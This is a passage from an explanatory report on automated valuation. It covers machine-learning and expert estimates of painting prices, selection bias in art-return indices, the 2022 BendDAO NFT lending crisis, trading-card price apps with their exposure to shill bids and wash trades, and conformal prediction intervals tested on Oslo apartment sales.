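Most paintings also rarely return to the market. In a database of about 2.3 million paintings, Korteweg, Kräussl and Verwijmeren (2016), in *Does it Pay to Invest in Art?*, could identify only 32,928 that sold more than once at auction between 1960 and 2013, with an average of 9.4 years between sales. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because dealers sometimes give a work a generic title to hide what they paid for it. Auction records also leave out private sales by galleries, dealers and artists, whose prices are harder to obtain. Researchers still rely on auction records because private sellers are widely thought to use auction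 prices as a benchmark.

### Estimates, reserves and unsold lots

Before most auctions, the auction house's experts publish a low and a high estimate for each lot, or item for sale. The owner and the house also agree on a reserve price, the lowest the owner will accept. The house keeps the reserve secret, and it can't be above the low estimate. If the highest bid reaches the reserve, the lot sells at that bid, known as the hammer price. If not, the lot is "bought in", meaning it goes back to its owner unsold.

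The width of the range between the low and high estimates indicates almost nothing about how sure the expert was, although the range looks like a prediction interval. *Biased Auctioneers* (Aubry, Kräussl and colleagues, 2023) examined 177 lots that Christie's had offered in the United States with a low estimate of $100,000. The high estimate was $150,000 for 175 of them.

Because the reserve depends on the estimate, an estimate that is too high can prevent the sale that would have shown the error. Suppose the bidding for a painting would stop at $80,000. The painting sells for that amount if the estimate is $70,000 to $100,000 and the reserve is $65,000, but it doesn't sell if the estimate is $100,000 to $150,000 and the reserve is $90,000. Anyone who tests the house's accuracy only on sold lots will therefore leave out the worse estimate.

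Such cases could be common. About 35% of the lots Aubry and colleagues studied failed to sell, and the median sold lot had a hammer price 12% below the midpoint of its two estimates. So fewer than half of the sold lots, and fewer than a third of all lots, reached the midpoint.

### A neural network that values paintings

Aubry and colleagues built an automated valuation model using data on nearly 1.2 million painting lots, by about 130,000 artists, auctioned between 2008 and 2015. The median hammer price was $3,271, but the average was $61,225 because a few paintings sell for many millions. They trained a neural network on the sales through 2014 and tested it on the 2015 sales.

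The network uses a photograph of each painting, along with three kinds of catalogue information:

- the artist's name, nationality, style, and years of birth and death
- the work's size, materials, year of creation and signature, and common words in its title, such as "portrait"
- the auction house, the city, and the month and year of the sale

One part of the network, of a type normally used to recognise objects in photographs, reduces the picture to ten numbers. Other parts similarly compress each piece of catalogue information, and a final part combines all these numbers into a predicted log price. The fitting data include 117,000 artists, many with few sales, so a network without this compression could memorise individual prices instead of learning what similar artists have in common. During fitting, the program also blanked out each input a fifth of the time so that the network could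 still value a work with missing details.

Unsold lots have no sale price, so Aubry and colleagues assigned each one 75% of its low estimate. For the test, they removed artists and auction houses that mostly sell cheap works, which left nearly 60,000 lots by more than 12,000 artists.

| Valuation | Variation in log price explained |
|---|---|
| Hedonic regression | 67.7% |
| Neural network without the photograph | 71.8% |
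| Neural network with the photograph | 74.2% |
| Auction house's estimate | over 90% |

The network explained about the same share of price variation as Bogin and Shui's best model did for rural homes (72.2%), but its errors were more than twice as large. The share explained depends on how widely prices vary, and paintings range from under $1,000 to tens of millions of dollars. A model that distinguishes a Picasso from a provincial watercolour will explain much of that variation even if its valuations of both are far off. Half of the prices in the test fell between 50% below and 43% above the network's valuation, a range of $5,000 to $14,300 for a painting valued at $10,000.

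The hedonic regression did worse than the neural network because it adds the same amount for a given size or material whoever the artist is. It therefore gave nearly the same value to all of Picasso's small oil paintings, whose actual prices varied widely. The network can learn that a feature matters more for one artist than for another, and its advantage was greatest for artists with many sales and a wide range of prices.

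Aubry and colleagues tested which inputs mattered by withholding them from the network. Without the auction house, city and month, it explained 67.5% of the variation. The figure fell to 43.8% when they also withheld the artist's name, and to 18.6% when they withheld all information about the artist and the period. The photograph added only 2.4 percentage points when the network had everything else, but almost 12 when it had no details of the auction or of the work's size, materials, title and markings. The network can evidently extract information about price from a picture, but the catalogue entry already contains most of it.

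Experts at Christie's and Sotheby's choose which works to accept, so a model that includes the auction house as an input benefits from their judgement, much as a Zestimate benefits from a home's asking price. An owner who hasn't yet approached an auction house can't supply this information and should expect a less accurate valuation.

The auction houses' score of over 90% also reflects some advantages. Their experts can examine a painting's condition and provenance, which the network had no data on. Bidders also see the estimate before they bid, which may move the price closer to it, as published Zestimates seem to do with house prices. Finally, Aubry and colleagues calculated the stand-in prices from the estimates, which raises the score. This last effect is probably small, since *Deep Learning for Art Market Valuation* (Mei, Moses and colleagues, 2025) found that estimates explained 93%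 of the variation in a test limited to works that had sold.

### Predicting which lots will go unsold

The network was less accurate than the experts, but its valuations contained information that their estimates lacked. More than 45% of lots failed to sell when the network's valuation was low compared with the auction house's estimate, against about 25% when it was high. A low valuation suggests that the estimate is too optimistic, and an optimistic estimate usually comes with a reserve that bidders won't reach.

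An auction house could use the network's valuation to choose which estimates in a catalogue of several hundred lots to check again before the catalogue is printed. But the valuation gives little information about any one lot. Adding it explained only 3.6% of the variation in the gap between prices and estimates.

The network was most likely to estimate prices more accurately than the experts when an artist's works were fairly cheap, sold often and fetched similar prices. It also did relatively well on recent works and on artists whom the experts had previously misjudged. It was least useful for expensive artists with a wide range of prices. The network's errors grew as an artist's prices varied more, while the experts' errors did not, presumably because an expert can see why one work is worth fifty times another. These tendencies are real but weak, and together they explain very little about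 whether the network or the experts came closer on a particular lot.

The network improves most on a simple regression for artists whose prices vary widely, but it is also least likely to outperform an expert on those artists. Like the iBuyers' algorithms, it is most competitive where items are uniform and sales are plentiful.

### Persistent errors by auctioneers

Aubry and colleagues found that the experts' errors were not random, since past errors helped predict new ones. They ranked the 2015 lots by how the artist's earlier works had sold relative to their estimates. In the quarter of lots whose artists had the worst record, prices again averaged about 21% below the midpoint of the estimate, counting unsold lots at their stand-in prices. In the quarter with the best record, prices roughly matched the midpoint. Some auction houses also set estimates that were consistently high or low.

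One reason may be that experts are slow to adjust. In 2015, estimates tended to be too high for artists whose works had recently resold at poor returns and too low for those with strong recent returns. This resembles the lag in Zillow's models when house price growth sped up and then slowed, although people set the auction estimates.

Aubry and colleagues then trained the network to predict the experts' errors directly. Its predictions explained 6.7% of the variation in those errors, or 5.3% without the estimate as an input. The figure fell to 3.4% without the auction house and other details of the sale, so part of the pattern comes from differences between auction houses.

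This is good evidence that estimates could predict prices better, but poor evidence that a machine should replace the people who make them, because auction houses also use estimates to influence owners and bidders. An auction house may set an estimate high to win a painting from a rival, or low to attract bidders and persuade the owner to accept a lower reserve. If it replaced its estimates with unbiased predictions, it might lose business to competitors that give owners higher estimates.

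The predictable part of the errors is also small, and correcting it still requires the expert's estimate. If a house's midpoints for an artist have been 20% too high, an analyst can multiply the next one by 0.83, but an expert must first look at the painting and set that midpoint. The network's valuation would usually be a worse starting point. Aubry and colleagues warn against treating their results as a contest between people and machines.

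The researchers also tested whether high estimates harm buyers. If a high estimate leads bidders to pay too much, they should earn less when they resell. Among 246 paintings bought in 2015 and resold by 2018, those whose estimates were low relative to the network's valuation earned slightly more, but the link was weak. Owners who resell within three years are also unusual, and their reasons for selling may affect the observed returns.

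### Which paintings come back to auction

Owners of paintings, like owners of houses, may be keener to sell when the value has risen, and a repeat-sales index would then overstate the return on art in general. Korteweg and colleagues corrected for this by jointly modelling each painting's price and its owner's decision to sell.

In their model, a painting's log value changes each year by the movement of the whole art market plus a random amount of its own. A second equation gives the chance that it sells that year:

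selling score = effect of the gain or loss since purchase + effect of time since purchase + effect of style + chance

The painting sells if the score is above zero. Gains and losses can affect the score differently, and the score can jump at the point where a loss becomes a gain. Some versions of the model also include the painting's size, world economic growth, and whether the artist has recently died.

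Nobody observes a painting's value between sales, so the computer simulates many possible price paths that fit the known sale prices. It also accounts for years without a sale. If owners tend to sell after a gain, a year without a sale is weak evidence that the painting hadn't gained much. In some versions, a failed auction is further evidence, because the painting was presumably worth no more than its low estimate.

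Owners were more likely to sell after a gain. A year after purchase, a painting that had risen by 10% had a 5.33% chance of selling in the next year, compared with 4.54% for one that had fallen by 10%. The chance jumped from 3.99% for a painting just below its purchase price to 5.14% for one just above it. But large losses were more likely to lead to a sale than small ones, so a graph of the chance of sale against the return has a lopsided V shape.

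| 1960 to 2013 | Uncorrected index | Corrected index |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual return | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Level in 2013, with 1960 set at 100 | 5,429 | 1,895 |

The Sharpe ratio is an investment's return above the risk-free rate, divided by its volatility. An investor who believed the uncorrected figures would have put a quarter to a third of a portfolio into a broad range of paintings, expecting a Sharpe ratio of 0.64 for the whole portfolio. That portfolio's ratio would have been 0.50 by the corrected figures, lower than the 0.59 available without any art.

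The V shape also means the bias can reverse. In a severe slump, owners are relatively likely to sell the many paintings that have lost a lot of value, so the uncorrected index exaggerates the fall. Masterworks (2026), a company that sells shares in paintings, advises investors to treat uncorrected art returns as an "optimistic ceiling". This is reasonable for a long-run average but can be wrong in a bad year.

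The size of the correction is uncertain because it depends partly on the model. In an earlier draft, Korteweg, Kräussl and Verwijmeren (2013) assumed a simpler relationship between returns and sales, and the average return fell further, from 10% to 6.5%. That draft covered fewer paintings and a shorter period, so the model may not account for the whole difference. Nobody can check either result against the true values of unsold paintings. The study also includes only paintings that sold at least twice, so it omits any that lost so much value that no auction house would accept them for resale. The true average return may therefore be lower still, and hammer prices don't include buyers' and sellers' fees.

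The bias matters to anyone who values a painting by updating its last price. At each index's average growth rate, a painting bought for $100,000 would be worth about $212,000 after ten years using the uncorrected index and $174,000 using the corrected one. The lower figure is the better guide for someone who owns a range of paintings and has no plans to sell. The higher figure may be closer for a work whose owner has just decided to sell, since that decision is a sign that the painting has done well.

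### Newer work with images and language models

Mei and colleagues tested whether a photograph can make up for a missing price history. They used 53,351 auction sales of at least $10,000 each, fitting models to sales from 1970 to 2021 and testing them on sales from 2022 to 2024. For works that had been to auction before, the photograph added almost nothing once the model had the previous price. Boosted trees without photographs explained 79% of the variation, as did the best neural network with photographs.

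For works new to auction, a neural network that used photographs explained up to 67% of the variation in price, while boosted trees without photographs explained 63%. Mei and colleagues conclude that images help most where valuation is hardest, which is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They tried five settings for how much detail the network keeps from each photograph, and the 67% comes from the setting that did best on the test sales. The other four scored between 57% and 64%, and only one of them beat the boosted trees. The test also included few new works. Because the researchers started from records of works that had come to auction more than once, their new works may not be typical of paintings that come to auction for the first time.

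The paper's average errors, about 5% for its best models and 3% for the auction houses' estimates, appear to be percentages of the logarithm of the price, not of the price itself. That would make the valuations much less accurate than the figures suggest. The median painting sold for $105,664, which has a natural logarithm of 11.57. Five percent of 11.57 is 0.58, which corresponds to a price 44% below the valuation or 78% above it. The 3% error for the estimates means missing by roughly 30% to 40%. The paper's separate analysis of the auction houses' errors gives figures of about that size.

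Combining the auction house's estimates with a machine-learning valuation hardly changed accuracy. For works that had sold before, the share of variation explained rose from 93.6% to 93.8%, and for new works it fell from 91.7% to 91.2%. Mei and colleagues argue that the combination is still fairer, because the estimates were too high for the cheapest works and too low for the most expensive, and the combination reduced both errors. But they sorted the works by sale price, so luck alone would produce some of this pattern, as it does in studies of property tax. When Aubry and colleagues related the errors to the estimate instead of the price, they found almost no such pattern.

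Mei and colleagues also tried to predict which works would sell, using equal numbers of sold and unsold lots. The best model was right 69% of the time. It correctly classified 77% of the unsold lots but wrongly classified 39% of the sold ones as unsold. In an ordinary auction where 35% of lots go unsold, it would be right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for simply predicting that every lot would sell. About half of the lots it predicted would go unsold would actually sell.

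A language model that could judge a painting's appeal from an image might still misjudge its price, because appeal and price can differ. For *Do Transaction Prices Reflect Visual Preference?*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,596 art prints that had sold for €10 to €395 and arranged them in sets of six. Three people ranked each set without seeing the prices. Most pairs of prints within a set had sold for the same price. Where the prices differed, people preferred the more expensive print only 35% of the time.

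If price and taste were unrelated, the figure should be about 50%, so something else probably lowered it. The researchers showed each set in order of rising price, so if people tended to favour the pictures they saw first, they would appear to prefer cheap ones. The result therefore doesn't show that buyers pay more for prints they like less.

On the 335 pairs where price and preference agreed, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol picked the preferred print 60% and 62% of the time, and an older program built to score images did so 66% of the time. With so few pairs, these differences could be due to chance. The study tested visual taste rather than valuation, and it used cheap prints without the artists' names, so its results are weak evidence of how well a chatbot could value a catalogued painting.

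A chatbot may be more useful for identifying the artist. Helen Plotkin, 88, bought a painting for $100 in a New York second-hand shop in 1966, according to ynet's *AI זיהה שזו יצירה היסטורית וציור שנרכש בגרושים לפני 60 שנה נמכר* (2026). Her son uploaded a photograph of it to Google's Gemini, which identified it as an original by the Scottish painter Francis Cadell. It sold at auction for about $250,000. This fits Aubry and colleagues' finding that the artist matters more to the price than anything else in the catalogue. But this is a single case, and chatbots' wrong identifications are seldom reported.

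### Commercial use

Auction houses seem to be using AI more for office work than for setting prices, at least in France. *L'IA en renfort des commissaires-priseurs* (Talbourdel, 2026) reports on a convention of French auctioneers in November 2026. Marc-Olivier Bernard, who heads an auction house near Paris, wanted AI to take over time-consuming work before a sale, from emails to estimate pages. The speakers broadly agreed that AI can't replace an expert, although auctioneers have an interest in saying so.

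The convention also heard from Art Recognition, a company whose software estimates the probability that a work is authentic. The company issues a certificate when that probability is above 60%, though its director, Carina Popovici, said the result isn't a final verdict. If these probabilities are accurate, almost 40% of works just above the threshold are not genuine. An attribution can change a price far more than an ordinary model error. A painting worth €100,000 if genuine and €2,000 if not has an expected value of about €61,000 at a probability of 60%, but an AVM that treats the certificate as proof would value it at €100,000.

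Masterworks buys paintings, places each in its own company and sells shares in it to the public. Its own staff value the paintings. Its director of appraisals signed *Fair Market Value Appraisal for Use by Masterworks Administrative Services, LLC* (Athanasopoulos, April 2026) and credited a senior appraiser with helping. Masterworks tells investors that the value they see between sales comes from these internal appraisals and that only a sale settles the price. It doesn't tell them how often it makes the appraisals. Its web page still contains a note for staff to confirm the frequency, because outside sources differed on it.

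Investors can also sell their shares to each other. *Masterworks "Redesigns" Secondary Market* (2026), a blog post by one investor, reports that shares were on offer at up to 50% below their appraised value. This is weak evidence that the appraisals are too high, because shares in a single painting are hard to sell and an owner who needs cash may accept much less than a proportional part of what the whole painting would sell for.

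Auction houses publish their estimates and results, so outsiders can calculate their errors, as Aubry and colleagues did. Masterworks' errors are harder to calculate. Its article on art returns explains the bias in other people's figures but gives no error rate for its own appraisals. An outsider could compare the last appraisal before each sale with the sale price. But if the appraisals are about as accurate as auction estimates, whose errors have a standard deviation of roughly 38%, it would take nearly 60 sales to distinguish an average overvaluation of 10% from chance.

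Those sales might not be representative either, because Masterworks chooses which paintings to sell. If it first sells those that attract offers above their appraised values, its appraisals will look cautious, while any overvalued paintings stay unsold and keep their appraised values. A lender that accepts paintings as security has the opposite problem, since it usually learns a price only when a borrower defaults and it has to sell.

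## Collectibles: NFT loans and trading-card prices

BendDAO, a lending platform that opened in March 2022, made loans against digital collectibles and valued them with software instead of human appraisers. The software took a price from online marketplaces, used it to limit how much each owner could borrow, and put the collectible up for auction if the price fell too far. In August 2022 the auctions drew hardly any bids, and the people who had funded the loans rushed to withdraw their money.

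The collectibles were non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are unique digital tokens, often tied to an image, whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. The best-known NFTs that BendDAO accepted came from the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of 10,000 cartoon apes. These had sold for more than $400,000 each earlier that year, according to The Defiant's *BendDAO Passes Emergency Changes Amid Liquidations*.

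BendDAO let NFT owners borrow ether (ETH), a cryptocurrency, from a shared pool that depositors funded to earn interest. Genç (2022) reports in *Subprimate crisis* that BendDAO had lent 56,000 ETH by late August. At the time, ETH was worth about $1,650, so the loans totaled about $92 million. The article prints $929 million, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

### The floor price as an estimate of value

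BendDAO valued every NFT at its collection's floor price, which is the lowest current asking price in the collection. If the cheapest Bored Ape was listed at 70 ETH, the software valued all 10,000 Apes at 70 ETH each.

Valuing every Ape at the floor price avoids the hardest part of valuing unique items. An Ape with rare features may be worth several times the floor, but few are worth much less, so the method seldom overvalues one Ape relative to the others. Its mistakes about individual Apes are mostly undervaluations, which protect the lender but give owners of rare Apes little reason to borrow. Most of the collateral was therefore probably worth close to the floor.

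A floor price is a weak basis for valuation because it is the asking price for a single item, which no buyer has yet agreed to pay. An owner who must sell an Ape today has to undercut the cheapest listing or accept whatever a buyer offers, and an owner who must sell twenty has to find twenty buyers.

Leow's *NFT Market Updates*, written for the crypto research company Nansen, explains that BendDAO's price feed took floor prices from two marketplaces, OpenSea and LooksRare. MixBytes, which audits blockchain software, describes how an account with administrator permission sent the prices to BendDAO's program. The feed therefore also depended on whoever controlled that account.

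BendDAO averaged the feed over time so nobody could force an auction by briefly listing one NFT at a very low price. If the average covered 24 hours, a one-hour listing at half the floor price would lower the feed by only 2%. But an average lags behind a falling market. If the floor price fell steadily by 10% over a day, the feed would end the day more than 5% above the real floor.

### How a loan worked

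Leow sets out the rules in force before the crisis. An owner could borrow up to 40% of the floor price. The software then tracked a number called the health factor:

health factor = (floor price × 0.9) / (debt + interest)

If the debt passed 90% of the floor price, the NFT went to auction for 48 hours, during which the borrower could still repay and keep it. The first bid had to exceed both the debt and 95% of the floor price. Each later bid had to exceed the previous one by at least 1% of the debt.

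Suppose an owner borrows 40 ETH against an Ape when the floor is 100 ETH, so the collateral appears to be worth two and a half times the loan. Some months later, interest has raised the debt to 42 ETH and the floor has fallen to 46 ETH, so the auction begins. The table assumes that marketplace fees and royalties take 5% of the price when a bidder resells the Ape.

| | Loan begins | Auction begins | Floor falls further |
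|---|---|---|---|
| Floor price | 100 ETH | 46 ETH | 40 ETH |
| Debt | 40 ETH | 42 ETH | 42 ETH |
| Health factor | 2.25 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Minimum bid | none | 43.7 ETH | 42 ETH |
| Proceeds of resale at the floor | none | 43.7 ETH | 38 ETH |
| Bidder's profit | none | 0 | −4 ETH |

When the auction begins, the feed shows collateral worth 4 ETH more than the debt. But a bidder who pays the minimum and resells at the floor price makes no profit, and has to lock up 43.7 ETH for two days. Once the floor price drops below the debt, the minimum bid is higher than the price of another Ape on the open market, so nobody has a reason to bid.

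The bidder also bears the risk of a fall in price, with little chance of gaining from a rise. If the floor rises during the 48 hours, the borrower will probably repay and take the Ape back, but if it falls, the borrower will leave the Ape and the bidder must pay more than it is now worth.

A trader might have paid 39 ETH for the Ape on the first day, returning 93% of the debt to the pool, but the software could not accept such a bid. Nikolai Yakovenko, who runs the price website DeepNFTValue, said in CoinDesk's *Bank Run at NFT Lender BendDAO Prompts Attempt to Avert Another Liquidity* (2022) that BendDAO refused to take a loss on any NFT, "which as a result makes them take a loss on everything." That was true in a falling market, but waiting would have been the better choice if prices had recovered.

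The main flaw was the late trigger for selling the collateral, not the loan limit. NFT prices could fall by more than half before a new loan at the limit of 40% of the floor price reached the trigger. But the software offered the NFT for sale only when the debt had reached 90% of the floor price, which left a tenth of that price to cover the discount, the fees and any further fall.

### August 2022

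On August 17 a trader known as Cirrus warned publicly that falling prices could force the sale of $59 million of NFTs. Leow reports that 45 Bored Apes had a health factor below 1.2 the next day. A 17% fall in the floor price would have sent all of them to auction.

On August 19 the floor price for Mutant Apes, a sister collection, fell to 13 ETH, and 19 NFTs reached the trigger. Only one of the 13 then at auction had a bid. Three more Bored Apes went up for auction the following day with a minimum bid of 66 ETH, and nobody bid on them.

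Depositors could see this happening, since the loans and auctions were public. They could get everything back by withdrawing early, but if they waited, the pool might hold only NFTs. By Sunday, August 21, the pool's reserve had fallen from more than 10,000 ETH to 5, according to both Genç and CoinDesk. Leow reports that it fell from 15,991 ETH to 15 within 48 hours, with about 14,500 ETH still owed to depositors. The figures differ possibly because they were taken at different times.

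BendDAO's software automatically raised the interest rate as ETH ran short, and the rate reached 100% a year on August 22. The higher rate gave borrowers a strong reason to repay. It also made their debts grow faster, and Leow points out that some might prefer to keep the ETH and abandon their NFTs.

Lin (2026), in *The Fragility of NFT-Backed Lending*, describes the crisis as a vicious cycle in which falling floor prices led to auctions, the auctions failed for lack of buyers, and the failures caused bad debts and panic. Owners who feared a wave of forced sales also had a reason to undercut one another, and each lower listing reduced the value of everyone's collateral through the price feed.

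Conor Moore, co-founder of the NFT finance company MetaStreet, compared BendDAO's loans with daily trading in the collateral. On August 21, BendDAO had about $20 million of loans secured by 241 Bored Apes, equal to 2,000% of the roughly $1 million of Bored Apes traded each day. When cryptocurrencies crashed in March 2020, loans from MakerDAO, a large lender against ether, were less than 2% of daily ether trading.

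The comparison somewhat exaggerates the immediate problem, because most of the 241 Apes were not up for auction. If the 66 ETH minimum bid was 95% of the floor price, an Ape cost about $115,000 and roughly nine were selling a day. At that rate, selling all 241 would have taken almost four weeks, even if nobody else had sold one. Selling the 45 Apes closest to auction would have taken about five days, which is still much longer than depositors were willing to wait.

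### The vote to change the rules

BendDAO could change its rules only by a vote of its token holders. *BIP#9 Adjusting Liquidation Threshold, Auction Period, and Interest Base Rate* (2022), proposed on August 22, began with an apology: "we underestimated how illiquid NFTs could be in a bear market". It passed the next day with 97.1% in favour.

The proposal cut auctions from 48 hours to four and removed the 95% rule for first bids. It raised the base interest rate to 20% and lowered the trigger for auctions in steps, from 90% of the floor to 85% on August 30 and eventually to 70% on September 20.

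In the worked example, a 70% trigger would have started the auction when the floor was 60 ETH. A bidder could then have offered just over the 42 ETH debt for an Ape that would bring in 57 ETH after fees. The pool would have recovered its money even if the best bid had been almost 30% below the floor. The rules would have allowed a much larger gap between an asking price and a real bid, though the feed would have been no more accurate.

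This extra safety exposed borrowers to earlier liquidation. A loan with a health factor of 1.28 under the old trigger would fall just below 1 under the new one, even if the floor price did not change. Some borrowers complained that they would lose their NFTs sooner, and The Block's *BendDAO fixing NFT liquidations could lead to Bored Apes selling* (2022) reported that up to 600 NFTs could face auction by late September if market conditions stayed the same.

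The shorter auctions also gave owners less protection. BendDAO had chosen 48 hours so that owners would not lose their NFTs overnight, and it now relied on the averaged feed to prevent anyone from faking a low floor. The longer window had protected owners from false price drops, but it drove bidders away when prices really fell.

### What happened to the lenders

The run ended within days. Borrowers repaid loans to rescue their NFTs, and some depositors returned. Genç reports a reserve of 7,479 ETH at the time of writing, and Leow reports 15,364 ETH after the vote. The Defiant reports that a buyer had already paid 73 ETH for a Bored Ape at auction on August 21, and that 20 more NFTs sold on August 23. Soon afterwards only one remained, an Ape whose debt exceeded the floor price by 0.57 ETH.

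These sales suggest that the feed's price was not wildly different from what an Ape could sell for. Several buyers were willing to pay close to the floor price once they could get an NFT in hours instead of days. The sales don't show that hundreds of buyers would have done so. Most of the collateral never had to be sold, because its owners repaid their loans.

Depositors who wanted to leave in August therefore seem to have faced a delay of a few days rather than a large loss. But on September 20, The Block's *NFT lender BendDAO proposes $80 million treasury investment fund* still reported a significant volume of bad debt and described a proposed fund that would put at least half its money into non-performing assets.

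Ten months later, BendDAO token holders voted to divert half of the platform's interest revenue into a reserve for bad debts until the reserve reached 200 ETH (*BIP#38*, 2023). The proposal gave no figure for past losses, so the final cost of the 2022 loans remains unclear. Such a reserve spreads the cost over later income, much as a company might recognise losses on unsold homes gradually instead of writing them down at once.

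BendDAO kept operating on a smaller scale. Users had about $18.5 million in it around May 2025, according to DefiLlama, which tracks such platforms. In February 2025, token holders approved a sale of NFTs that BendDAO owned, some of which may have come from defaulted loans. BendDAO also said that month that it was struggling to get enough votes for critical proposals. Its 2022 rescue, in which it rewrote its rules within a day, would have been harder with fewer voters.

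Several rivals had argued in 2022 that the shared pool was the mistake. Moore wanted each borrower and lender to agree on terms before a loan began, so that somebody with money at stake would look at the specific NFT. Gabe Frank, whose company Arcade made such loans, agreed. Their argument is reasonable, although both had products to sell. A lender who agrees to a fixed term and accepts the NFT if the borrower defaults doesn't need a price feed to trigger an auction.

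Such loans still depend on people wanting NFTs. The Defiant's *NFT Lending TVL Nears All-Time Lows* found about $300,000 left in Arcade, down more than 98% from March 2024. Live Bitcoin News' *NFTfi to Close Despite Processing $737M in NFT Loans* (2026) reported that NFTfi, which also matched individual borrowers and lenders, had announced it would close its website on August 31, 2026. It had processed $737 million of loans, but the market had become too small to cover its costs. In October, Radar Digital's *Blur will close site in November and end new loans on Blend* (2026) reported that another large lender planned to stop too. These closures are evidence of falling demand, not of bad valuations.

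### Graded trading cards

The market for physical trading cards falls between those for paintings and houses. The printer made many copies of each card, so a recent sale of the same card is a much better guide to a card's price than a sale of another work by the same artist is to a painting's. The copies differ mainly in condition, and an online photograph may not show a crease or a trimmed edge.

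Grading companies such as PSA examine a card, check that it is genuine, grade it, usually from 1 to 10, and seal it in plastic. Two copies of a card with the same grade are then close substitutes. Grading lets a valuation model use condition as data instead of leaving it in the error term. Most house records don't do this for damp or a failing roof.

Grading also divides a card's sales into smaller groups. Suppose a card sells 48 times a year. Those 48 prices are hard to compare without grades, since a perfect copy may cost many times as much as a worn one. Once the sales are sorted by grade, an app may have 15 sales of grade 8 copies and only two of grade 10 copies, which leaves the fewest sales for the most valuable copies.

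Price apps typically start with recent sales of the same card in the same grade and take an average or the latest price. If there are no such sales, an app can estimate from sales in another grade. If a grade 9 copy sells for $1,000 and grade 10 copies of similar cards usually cost four times as much as grade 9 copies, it can value the grade 10 copy at $4,000. But if that ratio varies between three and five from card to card, the card's value could be anywhere from $3,000 to $5,000, before counting any error in the $1,000.

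Grading companies also publish how many copies of a card they have graded at each level. These counts show how scarce a grade is and help an app choose which cards to treat as similar. They measure supply only roughly, because they omit ungraded copies and may include a card twice if its owner breaks open the case and resubmits it in the hope of a better grade.

A high sale price can also increase the counts. If a grade 10 copy sells for $4,000 when only 20 exist, other owners have a reason to submit theirs for grading. If the count reaches 60 before the next sale, the old price may be far too high, but an app that relies on the last sale will keep showing it.

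### Shill bids, unpaid sales and wash trades

In shill bidding, a seller or an accomplice bids on the seller's own item to push up the price. If the shill wins, no real buyer pays, but the auction site may still list the card as sold. An honest auction leaves the same false record if the winner never pays.

Suppose an app has four real sales of a card, at $900, $950, $1,000 and $1,050. The average and the median are both $975. One false sale at $1,600 raises the average to $1,100 but the median only to $1,000, so the median is much safer as long as most of the sales are real. If the app uses only the last three sales and two of them are false sales at $1,600, the median is $1,600. With 100 sales, two false ones would barely change either figure.

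Checking for payment removes sales that fell through, but it doesn't remove every effect of shill bidding. If one collector would pay $1,300 for a card and the next would pay $1,000, an auction without shills ends at about $1,000. A shill who bids $1,250 makes the first collector pay slightly more than $1,250. Because the buyer does pay, the sale looks genuine and raises the value the app shows the next owner.

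NFT traders can create false sales more cheaply than card traders, because one person can control several accounts and nothing has to be shipped. *A Game of NFTs* (2022) defines wash trading as colluding users trading the same asset among themselves to create artificial activity. Traders may do this to make an NFT seem more in demand than it is, or to collect the rewards some marketplaces pay for trading volume.

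Wash trades did not directly change the price BendDAO used, because its feed relied on asking prices. A group of owners trying to raise a floor price would have to buy or withdraw every cheaper listing. The 40% loan limit was a good defence against this, because a borrower who planned to keep the ETH and abandon the NFT would profit only if the feed had risen to more than two and a half times what the NFT would sell for. A card lender who used an app's values would need a similar margin, especially for cards with only two or three recent sales.

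A fair test of a card app would record its values before each auction, as in the tests of off-market Zestimates, and report errors separately for cards with many recent sales and cards with few. Even then, shill bids that raised both the earlier prices and the test prices would make the app look accurate. To detect this, the tester would need the bidders' identities, which usually only the auction site has.

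## Prediction intervals and the US rule on valuation models

BendDAO applied the same loan limit, 40% of the floor price, to every NFT in a collection. A prediction interval lets a lender set a limit for each item and lend less where the valuation is less certain. This works only if the interval contains the sale price as often as intended. Intervals based on a bell curve can fail to do so because valuation errors may include more large misses than the curve predicts, as Zestimate errors in the Chicago area did.

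Conformal prediction avoids the bell curve by taking the width of the interval directly from the model's past errors.

### How past errors set the width

The modeller fits the AVM without some of the available sales, say 99, then uses it to value those homes. The modeller divides each error by the estimate, ignores its sign, and sorts the results from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, the modeller takes the 90th result. If it is 15%, each new home gets an interval from 15% below its estimate to 15% above, which is $255,000 to $345,000 for a home valued at $300,000.

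When the new home sells, its error brings the total to 100. If nothing sets the new home apart from the held-back ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th held-back error, so the sale price falls inside the interval.

Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, state the general guarantee as

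P(sale price is inside the interval) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted chance of a miss, here 10%. The share of sale prices that fall inside their intervals is known as coverage. The guarantee holds for any model and any pattern of errors, though a poor model gets wide intervals. It does require the old and new sales to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. In practice, the new homes have to resemble the held-back ones, and the market can't have moved in between.

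### Why 90% coverage can hide a 60% group

Suppose the modeller applies the 15% interval to 1,000 new homes, of which 900 are in a city and 100 are in remote places. The interval contains the sale price of 840 city homes (93.3%) and 60 remote homes (60%), or 900 of the 1,000 homes overall, which matches the intended 90%. But a lender who relies on the interval for remote homes will be wrong four times in ten instead of one time in ten.

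If the errors in each group follow a bell curve, the city homes need an interval of 13.5% either way and the remote homes need 29%. For a home valued at $300,000, that is about $40,000 either way in the city and $88,000 in a remote place. The shared interval is slightly too wide for the city homes, which are the majority, and about half as wide as it should be for the remote ones.

One remedy is to sort the held-back sales into groups and take a separate percentile for each, but the groups can't be narrowed to individual homes. Hjort and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible combination of features unless its intervals are infinitely wide. The modeller therefore has to choose the groups, and coverage can still be uneven within each one.

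### A test on Oslo apartments

Hjort and colleagues tested several ways of making coverage more even, using 26,362 apartment sales in Oslo from 2016 and 2017. They split the sales at random into three equal parts, fitted boosted trees to the first, measured the errors on the second and checked the intervals on the third. They repeated the whole procedure 30 times. Their code is public. The data are private and belong to Eiendomsverdi, the company Anders Hjort works for.

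They compared four ways of measuring an error:

- the plain difference between estimate and price, in kroner
- that difference divided by the estimate
- the difference divided by a forecast of how large the error should be, based on the apartment's size and the month
- the distance from a range that a second model has already predicted, a method called quantile regression

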